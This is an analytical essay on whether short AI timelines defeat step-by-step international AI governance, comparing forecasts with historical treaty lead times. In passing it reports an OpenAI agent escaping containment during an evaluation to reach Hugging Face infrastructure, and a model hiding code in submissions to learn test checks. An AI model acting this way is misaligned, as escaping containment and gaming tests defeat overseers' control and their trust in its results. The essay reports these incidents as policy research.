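# Short AI Timelines as an Objection to Building International Institutions Step by Step

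## What is the objection, and what is it aimed at?

Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many plans for governing advanced artificial intelligence across borders, and many of these plans start small. States would first set up a panel of scientists or a forum for talks, then add common rules, inspectors and penalties once enough of them agree. The objection from short timelines is that AI may become dangerous enough to need inspectors and penalties before states have put them in place.

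A *regime* is the set of rules, bodies and procedures that states use to govern one subject together. The nuclear non-proliferation regime, for instance, consists of a treaty, an inspectorate (the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA) and decades of practice around the two. *Verification* is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. The objection is to *incremental institution building*, which means starting with weak or narrow international arrangements and adding members, powers and inspection in later stages. Some of the people who press the objection hardest want a stricter treaty than the gradualists do, and want it sooner, so it need not be an objection to international governance as such.

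*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Superintelligence*, a higher bar, is AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Others use different definitions. In a working note, the research organisation Forethought defines an "AI revolution" as a speed-up in technological development comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with the resulting problems arriving together over perhaps a few months or years. Bernie Sanders, the US senator who called in September 2026 for a permanent ban on superintelligence, defines it as a mind smarter than any human that can also operate independently beyond human control, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

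*AI timelines* are estimates, best given as probabilities, of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. These levels differ widely, so two people can give different dates without disagreeing. In this debate, "short" means within about ten years, and often within two to five.

### A typical staged proposal

The idea of a single powerful agency came first. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea. Less than a year later, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for one institution had faded. Many experts instead expected a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping bodies with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the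 others.

The United Nations High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Guterres convened, proposed a staged plan along these lines in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024). The plan included an international scientific panel to give governments a common picture of the technology, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, help for poorer countries, and a small office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate this work. The body did not recommend an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement. In its view, nobody had yet made the case for one, and member states showed little appetite for an expensive new organisation. If the risks grew more serious and more concentrated, however, states might have to consider such an agency, which could monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and verify compliance.

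The advisers cited chemical weapons as a precedent for this kind of growth. The rules developed from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, through the Geneva Protocol of 1925, to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. That took 94 years, so the example also illustrates the objection that building institutions step by step is too slow if AI timelines are short.

Other proposals involve different actors but follow the same order. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, 2026) starts with independent evaluation and voluntary pledges between laboratories, then moves to binding rules and finally to an international enforcement body. Chesterman and Hall, who both sat on the UN advisory body, want to move faster. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), they call for a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency as the next step. But even their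 agency would begin as a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions and companies, limit its work to evidence, testing standards and incident reports, and build its legitimacy over time.

The gradualists have reasons for the order, and anyone who raises the objection has to answer them. One reason is the need for expertise. The Carnegie Endowment paper treats a shared scientific baseline as a precondition for cooperation, because private corporations develop most of the advanced systems and disclose too little about them. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, makes a related point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that scientific assessments that were both credible and politically legitimate helped to spur collective action on climate change and biodiversity, and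 that bodies which lose that balance lose their authority and wither.

Another reason to build institutions step by step is that states must consent to treaties. Treaties are slow to negotiate and ratify, and the Carnegie paper predicted that this would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. States can agree on non-binding principles much sooner, and international organisations can then incorporate those principles into their regular work.

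Going step by step is also meant to build trust. The United Nations advisers hoped that joint work on training and computing capacity would create habits of cooperation among rivals. The Korea Times piece points to November 2024, when Washington and Beijing agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, though their rivalry was unchanged. On this view, each stage makes the next one easier, because a government that has spent years arguing over the same evidence as its rivals, and testing models to the same standard, has less to fear from an inspector.

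By late 2026 the early stages of the step-by-step approach existed. The UN's scientific panel first met on 3 March, and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July. The General Assembly planned an informal plenary for 15 December, and another Dialogue was due in May 2027. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reported that it was still unsettled who would have enforcement power. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that on 23 November Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent oversight. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that he warned in the same speech that the technology was advancing faster than efforts to make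 it safe.

### The objection in four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. An international regime strong enough to control dangerous AI needs B years to become effective, counting from the decision to build it to the day it works. (This interval is the regime's *lead time*.)
2. AI that requires such a regime may arrive in T years.
3. T may well be smaller than B.
4. A regime that arrives after the AI it exists to govern has little value.

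So states that rely on building step by step run a serious risk of having no working regime when they need one. The conclusion is about risk, and the argument does not require anyone to know that T is smaller than B. Suppose a regime that is ready in time is worth V, and one that comes late is worth L. The expected worth of the step-by-step programme is then

P(B ≤ T) × V + P(B > T) × L.

The objector holds that the second probability is substantial and that L is close to zero. A defender of gradual building can dispute either claim.

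Different evidence bears on each premise. The evidence for B comes from the history of treaties, specifically how long earlier regimes took to get from a proposal to working inspection. Estimates of T come from forecasters, and their dates are useful here only if they specify which level of AI they mean.

Comparing B and T is difficult because they can influence each other. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a research paper from the London think tank Chatham House, argue that politics is holding back international rules, since the United States and China put national advantage before cooperation. A crisis could break that deadlock and speed up decisions. If they are right, B may be indefinitely long until something goes badly wrong, and fairly short afterwards. T can change too. The slowdown proposed in The Korea Times piece is meant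 to lengthen T, so that states have time to build verification, independent assessment of dangerous capabilities and shared monitoring of incidents.

The premise about lateness looks the most open to dispute. An unfinished regime may still be useful, because a scientific panel can identify a dangerous system even if no inspector can stop it. Transformative AI may also arrive over several years, which would make lateness a matter of degree. The objection to gradual building depends on this premise as much as on the dates.

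States might be able to make B smaller by drafting treaty text before anyone is ready to sign it, or by developing verification tools before there is an agreement to verify. Either would help only if governments used the prepared material when it was needed. Even then, T could turn out smaller than the shortened B, which would leave states with only the measures that need no regime.

### Three versions of the complaint

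People who say governance is too slow can mean at least three different things, and an answer to one may not answer the others.

The simplest version of the objection is that the step-by-step process is too slow to finish. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reached this view after writing ten scenarios of how AI might affect society. Its paper *The closing window for AI governance* describes a mismatch between regulatory processes that take years and a technology that changes in months. The centre's researchers expect the chance to lay down basic frameworks and safety standards to shrink as AI advances. They also doubt that states could verify an agreement, because satellites can find a large data centre but the work that matters happens in software, which outsiders cannot see. Cooperation between the major powers might therefore become feasible only after serious incidents.

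Much of this rests on scenarios that the Centre wrote itself. The only measured duration is for the European Union's AI Act, which took over three years to pass. The Act is a weak guide to how long a global treaty would take. A treaty would probably take longer, because the EU already had a parliament, a civil service and courts when it began work on the Act.

The UN's own process provides better evidence. In 2024 the United Nations advisers suggested thresholds at which states might start to consider a full agency, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Biometric Update, the UN's scientific panel described the episode as one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of a path to losing human control.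 The incident happened in testing and does not show that the threshold has been crossed. But the panel, which states set up for the first stage, was already reporting on something close to the condition for the last stage, with very little in place between the two.

The next form of the objection is that a regime will adapt too slowly once it exists. In a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Laying the foundations for AI governance*, Xue Lan, a Chinese scholar of public policy, treated the gap in speed between technology and governance as the fundamental problem. The Centre for Future Generations researchers warn that AI which speeds up its own development could make a framework obsolete within months of its taking effect. This worry can apply even if T is not smaller than B, because a regime can enter into force with years to spare and still inspect the wrong thing. It depends on whether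 the technology outgrows the rules faster than states can amend them.

It is also a reason not to rush. The same researchers fear that the AI Act came too early and may lock institutions into preparing for a course that AI does not take. They recommend technical expertise inside government, policy processes that allow quick revision, and better foresight. Gradualists claim that their approach is adaptable. The Carnegie Endowment paper recommends a loose complex of bodies partly because its rules can evolve with the technology more easily than those of a single large treaty.

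The remaining version of the objection is that building institutions takes scarce time and attention away from more useful work. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht counts proposals for international frameworks among the most careful work in AI policy, but observes that many of the most promising attempts have ended in quagmires at best. He objects to anything states set up before powerful AI arrives, including conditional commitments, so his objection covers treaties prepared for later use as well as slow agencies. Supporting it would require showing that the same people could do something more useful elsewhere, and it isn't obvious that a climate-style scientific panel would reduce the number of people available for arms inspections.

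Supporters of the UN process share some of these worries. Chesterman and Hall list speed first among four problems. The United Nations advisers conceded that waiting for a threat to emerge might make any response too late, but recommended monitoring as a reasonable first step. The mildest form of the objection comes from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In *Statement*, a response to world leaders' calls at the UN in September 2026, Aguirre (2026) welcomed coordination and capacity-building but held that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

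### Three conclusions people draw

Accepting the premises does not settle what to do next.

Some want to skip the early stages and start with a binding ban. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Persuasion, argues that the United States should prohibit superintelligence at home and seek an international agreement to prohibit it elsewhere. He sees this as urgent because verification may get harder. Building such a system currently takes an industrial operation large enough for outsiders to monitor, but better algorithms and smaller chips could remove that advantage. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, proposes the same sequence for the United Kingdom, with a ban on British soil and then a coalition of states for a global one. Both plans still move in steps from a national ban to a worldwide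 one, and the worldwide ban would need verification, which would itself take time to prepare.

Others would keep the later stages and prepare them now. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaty frameworks in advance, so that states could adopt them in a crisis, and creating public AI safety institutes that already have emergency mandates. They think governance that waits for voluntary restraint will arrive too late, if at all, and governance that states improvise after a disaster may be badly designed.

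The last group would rely on national law, companies' own controls or other alternatives to international institutions. Leicht's complaint about wasted effort suggests this approach. These measures can have real effects without a treaty. According to Biometric Update, a US government directive in June 2026 required the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Company controls have a different weakness, since each provider decides for itself whom to trust and when to cut off access. A system that a firm builds in one country, hosts in a second and sells worldwide is also still subject to different rules in each country.

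## How much time might there be?

Whether T is smaller than B depends on which event T counts down to. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi separates several dates that people call a timeline, including the arrival of a particular capability, the moment when AI has taken over AI research, and the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These dates may be years apart. In November 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now directs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave the point of no return a 50% chance of coming by 2030, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

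### Which date is the deadline?

One possible deadline is the automation of AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which AIs do the research and produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Rules that took effect during that time could soon be obsolete. Superintelligence is a later and firmer deadline, since a treaty to prevent it has no purpose once someone has built it.

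Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of superintelligence. They share Miotti's worry that delay could make verification infeasible. That worry implies a deadline that does not depend on how capable AI has become.

Their draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps in training) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs need neither. It also bans anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored facilities. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. These rules are practical because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make.

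Better algorithms weaken the limits, because they reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. If that continued, a capability that needs C₀ operations today would need C₀ / 3^t after t years. The fall from 10^24 to 10^22 would then take

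t = ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

So in a little over four years, a run that nobody has to report could produce a model that only a prohibited run could produce today. Sixteen H100s, each working at half its nominal speed of about 10^15 operations a second, could finish the unreported run in about two weeks. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the four years would become two.

This is an illustration, and under the draft agreement states could lower the thresholds and would restrict research that makes algorithms more efficient. But the research restrictions would start only when the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues concede that models trained at the 10^24 limit will be more capable by then, perhaps much more.

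Hardware can also spread. Every year without tracking adds chips that inspectors would later have to find, and new manufacturers could ease the supply bottleneck that makes tracking feasible. Developers may also be able to train models on hardware spread across several sites. In *Import AI 456*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark describes a Google experiment that trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, roughly what existing connections between data centres provide. The experiment weakens the assumption that a serious training run must happen in one conspicuous place, although the model was small by frontier standards and Google's data centres are not hidden.

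None of these changes requires AI to be close to superintelligence, so agreements could become impossible to verify before superintelligence arrives. This would probably not happen for all developers at once. The first superintelligence would most likely come from a very large data centre, the easiest kind to inspect, while small groups copying older capabilities would become hard to detect sooner. An agreement between the leading developers might therefore remain verifiable for longer than one that has to bind the whole world. Theft could narrow that difference, since a stolen training recipe or a copied model saves the thief most of the work.

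If E is the number of years until verifiability expires, then the real deadline for a regime that depends on inspection is D = min(T, E). D can never be later than T, so

P(B ≤ D) ≤ P(B ≤ T).

Forecasters mostly estimate T. Even a correct forecast of superintelligence would therefore tend to overstate the time available for building an inspectorate.

### The fast forecasts

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its forecasts use three milestones. An *automated coder* exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when a company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all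 cognitive tasks, which makes it close to superintelligence.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of the change came from new measurements and part from judgement. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. He cut that to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

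In August the AI Futures Project added a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that the excess over one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months,

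or until about May 2028. Methods based on companies' revenue and on the length of tasks that AI can complete gave similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although the same people chose the inputs to all three. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, thought that the model was overconfident. He lowered its probabilities to 60% for an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

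Forecast timelines shortened sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

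METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic influenced them most. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models, and the group read its estimate as a 1.7-fold acceleration. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They discarded the simulated futures that did not match the estimate, and in those that remained, the median date for the arrival of the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One of them extended Anthropic's published graph of how much of its research AI carries out, and gave a date of late 2027.

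When a result occurs that a model gave less than a 4% chance, that is a reason to change the forecast, but also to trust the model less. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusion. They also published quickly and warned of possible errors.

Others moved in the same direction. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development continued at its current pace, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*. The blogger thezvi thought a superhuman researcher was somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027. These forecasts are not independent, because all the forecasters were responding to METR's report. Even most people who worry about AI takeover still expected the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months,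 according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that OpenAI claims strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. A company has reasons to announce ambitious targets whether or not it expects to meet them, but this target does at least show what one of the leading developers is trying to build, and by when.

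The AI Futures forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development down, so they describe the time available to institutions if nobody intervenes.

### The slow forecast

The main evidence for longer timelines comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median expert gave a date of 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

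Because of that condition, a person who holds both median views gives AGI a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of arriving by 2050, so their unconditional median is later than 2050. The definition is also demanding, since AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel has to agree that it exists.

The survey covers a broader group than the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which is a reason to take it seriously. But the institute collected the answers in April and May 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic. Even if the median of 2050 is correct, institutions may have less time than that, because AI could be dangerous long before it outperforms good professionals in every such occupation.

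### What the measurements show

The best-known measure of progress is METR's *time horizon*. METR gives an AI agent a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

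p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β), which is always shorter. An agent with a 50% horizon of a week therefore fails half of the week-long tasks and cannot simply replace an employee for a week.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Drawing on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November the doubling time was about 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

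Time horizons have become harder to measure as models have improved. The January set contained 228 tasks, of which only 31 were eight hours or longer. METR had timed humans on just five of those and had to estimate the rest. By May METR regarded any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable on this set. In June METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. For example, the model had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the tests would check. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurement with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

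Progress looks much weaker on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, but training one to choose a good research direction is much harder.

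Data from inside the companies supports both shorter and longer timelines. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Staff credited humans with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models.

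Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures like these show benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in messy, real work. If agents complete slightly under half of the tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon at OpenAI is a few hours at most, less than a tenth of the working-week horizon on METR's chart. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts imply. This is the strongest evidence against the fast view, but OpenAI warns that employees may have changed the tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they delegated harder tasks, the figures understate progress.

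Whether AI is now speeding up its own development is disputed. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Two months later, after eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

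The estimate is less certain than the reactions to it suggest. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up was 1.9-fold on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, but that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced it to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that this made the work harder to check but argued that publishing the details would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

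A doubled pace does not by itself contradict Cunningham and colleagues. AI could make research twice as fast while each further advance becomes harder to find, and the pace would then settle at the higher level. Research would keep accelerating only if each new generation of AI sped it up by more than the growing difficulty slowed it down. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times.

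### Why experts disagree by decades

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Wesney (2026), in *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI*, notes that the median forecast in expert surveys moves by more than seventy years when the question changes from AI that can do all cognitive tasks to the full automation of all occupations. Forecasts about occupations may include time to build robots or reorganise firms.

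Different definitions don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts. Top-expert-dominating AI requires at least as much skill as the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Part of the remaining gap arises because they assumed no deliberate slowdown and had seen METR's report. The rest comes from disagreement about how AI will develop.

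How much time there is depends mainly on the feedback loop. If automated research makes AI better at research, decades of ordinary progress could fit into a few years, but automating the programming will not have that effect if experiments, chips or judgement hold the process back. Clark summarises an economic model in which fully automating software research, and nothing else, only just reaches the threshold for explosive growth. In the model, automating a task in chip design has about five times as much effect as automating one in software research. With software research fully automated and 5% automation elsewhere, explosive growth begins after about six years. That outcome is closer to transformative AI than to superintelligence, and small changes in the inputs would alter it.

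People also disagree about how far to extend a trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. The recent gains came partly from devoting a rising share of computation to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that share cannot rise forever. The choice of task also matters a great deal. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on easily checked programming tasks will be years to decades, while the 90% horizon will be more like hours or days.

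Some of the disagreement comes from intuition. Lifland and Kokotajlo worked with the same model and the same evidence in early 2026, and their forecasts still differed by two years. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's work, Lifland attributed the largest difference outside the model to "vibes", saying Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents led to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028.

### Probability by date

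The table groups forecasts by milestone, and only forecasts of the same milestone are directly comparable. Of the different milestones, top-expert-dominating AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI are the most similar.

| Milestone | Forecaster and date of forecast | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, April 2026 (AI Futures Project) | 50% by mid-2028 | None stated |
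| Automated coder | Lifland, April 2026 (AI Futures Project) | 50% by mid-2030 | None stated |
| Automated coder | Halstead, August 2026 (AI Futures Project) | 60% by January 2030; 80% by January 2035 | Development as fast as technically feasible |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo, August 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | 50% before 2029 | Development as fast as technically feasible |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | More likely than not by the end of 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
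| Superhuman AI researcher | thezvi, November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% by the end of 2027 | None stated |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Superintelligence | Christiano, November 2026 (HeadTopics) | About 33% by November 2027 | Current pace continues |
| AGI, as the survey defines it | Median expert, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 50% by 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
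| AGI, as the survey defines it | Median superforecaster, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 50% by 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

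## How long do international regimes take to build?

Estimates of how long international regimes take to build range from months to decades, partly because treaties differ and partly because people choose different events as the start and end. People who think step-by-step building is too slow often say that regimes take decades, and the 94 years that the UN's advisers counted for chemical weapons would support them. Other efforts were much faster. States founded the IAEA less than four years after it was proposed, and in 1986 they brought a treaty on nuclear accidents into force about six months after the accident that prompted it.

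### The steps in a lead time

A regime with inspectors usually goes through six steps.

1. Someone proposes it, and governments eventually agree to negotiate.
2. Diplomats negotiate a text and open it for signature.
3. States ratify it. A signature signals support, but most treaties bind a state only once it has ratified, which often requires a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force when enough states have done so.
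4. The new organisation hires staff, agrees a budget and writes its procedures.
5. Inspectors make their first visits.
6. The regime becomes able to catch a determined cheat, meaning a party that works hard to hide what it is doing.

B does not include the time governments take to decide to build a regime, because it is counted from that decision. If deciding takes A years, a working regime is A + B years away, and A + B has to be smaller than T. States have not yet decided to build an inspectorate for AI. When Guterres asked them in November for a framework within a year, he was still trying to get that decision.

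The steps in building a regime can overlap. Signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention set up a preparatory commission in 1993, which recruited and trained inspectors while parliaments were still ratifying the convention. The inspectors made their first visits in June 1997, about five weeks after the treaty entered into force.

### Dates and durations

The table below gives the main dates for six older treaties, the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement and the three existing arrangements for AI. All the older treaties remain in force.

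| Arrangement | First proposal | Formal talks begin | Opens for signature | Enters into force | First inspection or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA statute | December 1953 | 1954 | 26 October 1956 | 29 July 1957 | 1962 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | August 1965 | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | February 1972 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | March 1980 | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | June 1997 |
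| Montreal Protocol | 1974 | December 1986 | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | July 1989 |
| Nuclear accidents: notification | April 1986 | July 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 | No inspections |
| Nuclear accidents: assistance | April 1986 | July 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 26 February 1987 | No inspections |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | March 2021 | February 2022 | Not yet open | Not in force | None |
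| Council of Europe AI convention | 2019 | 2022 | 5 September 2024 | Not in force | None |
| UN scientific panel on AI | September 2024 | 2025 | No treaty | Created August 2025 | July 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI | September 2024 | 2025 | No treaty | Created August 2025 | July 2026 |

The dates of first proposal are the least certain, because somebody has usually suggested an idea before the person who gets the credit. For the IAEA, I use the date of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly. For the Non-Proliferation Treaty, I use Ireland's first initiative at the UN, and for chemical weapons, the year the disarmament conference in Geneva put them on its agenda. For the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, I use the year two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published their warning about these chemicals.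 For the accident conventions, I use the date of the Chernobyl explosion.

"First use" also means different things for different treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on the IAEA's inspectors, so its first use is dated to February 1972, when the first inspection agreement written for the treaty took effect, in Finland. The Montreal Protocol has no international inspectorate, so its first use is dated to July 1989, when its first limits began to apply.

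Converted into years, the steps look like this:

| Treaty | Proposal to formal talks | Talks to signature | Signature to entry into force | Entry into force to first inspection or use | Longest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA statute | Under 1 | 2 to 3 | 0.8 | About 5 | Setting up inspections |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 7 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.9 | Getting to formal talks |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 12 | 12.8 | 4.3 | 0.1 | Negotiation |
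| Montreal Protocol | About 12 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | Getting to formal talks |
| Accident notification | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | None | Getting to formal talks |
| Accident assistance | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | None | Ratification |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | 0.9 | 4.8 so far | Not begun | Not begun | Negotiation |
| Council of Europe AI convention | About 3 | About 2 | 2.2 so far | Not begun | Preparation, so far |

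For the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, the slowest part was getting governments to start formal talks. The formal talks on the Montreal Protocol took only nine months. For chemical weapons, the talks were the longest stage, though the years before them were nearly as long. So if the great powers decided tomorrow that they wanted an AI treaty, they would skip the stage that took longest for some earlier regimes.

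The IAEA's statute allowed for inspections, but its board approved the first rules for them only in 1961, and inspectors could go only where a state had accepted them. The Chemical Weapons Convention's negotiators instead wrote detailed inspection rules into the treaty and its annexes, which helps explain both the long talks and the quick start afterwards. A short text can enter into force early and leave the hard questions about access for later, but states still have to answer them before inspectors can do much.

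### Do regimes take decades?

How long a regime takes to build depends on which steps one counts. The five older regimes took about 0.3, 2.1, 3.6, 4.6 and 17.1 years from the start of formal talks to entry into force, a median of 3.6 years. These figures use the notification convention to represent the two accident conventions, and count the IAEA from Eisenhower's speech because talks followed it so closely.

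The same five regimes took about 0.5, 3.6, 11, 14.5 and 29 years from the first proposal, with a median of 11. Including the early years therefore triples the median.

First inspections took longer. They came roughly six and a half years after talks began for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and 17 years after for chemical weapons, while the IAEA's came about eight and a half years after Eisenhower's speech. In this small sample, treaties did not take "decades" to enter into force once governments were negotiating seriously, and the word overstates the wait for most first inspections. It fairly describes how long nuclear inspectors took to become good at finding hidden programmes.

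The 94 years for chemical weapons are measured from the first Hague Conference. The working group that began the formal talks first met in 1980, 13 years before the treaty was signed and 17 before it entered into force. The longer count is a useful record of how long the world lived without an inspected ban, but it is a poor estimate of how long diplomats need to write one.

### Why some treaties enter into force quickly

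The time between signature and entry into force depends partly on the number of ratifications that the text requires. If k is that number, then

time to entry into force = time until the k-th required ratification + any fixed waiting period.

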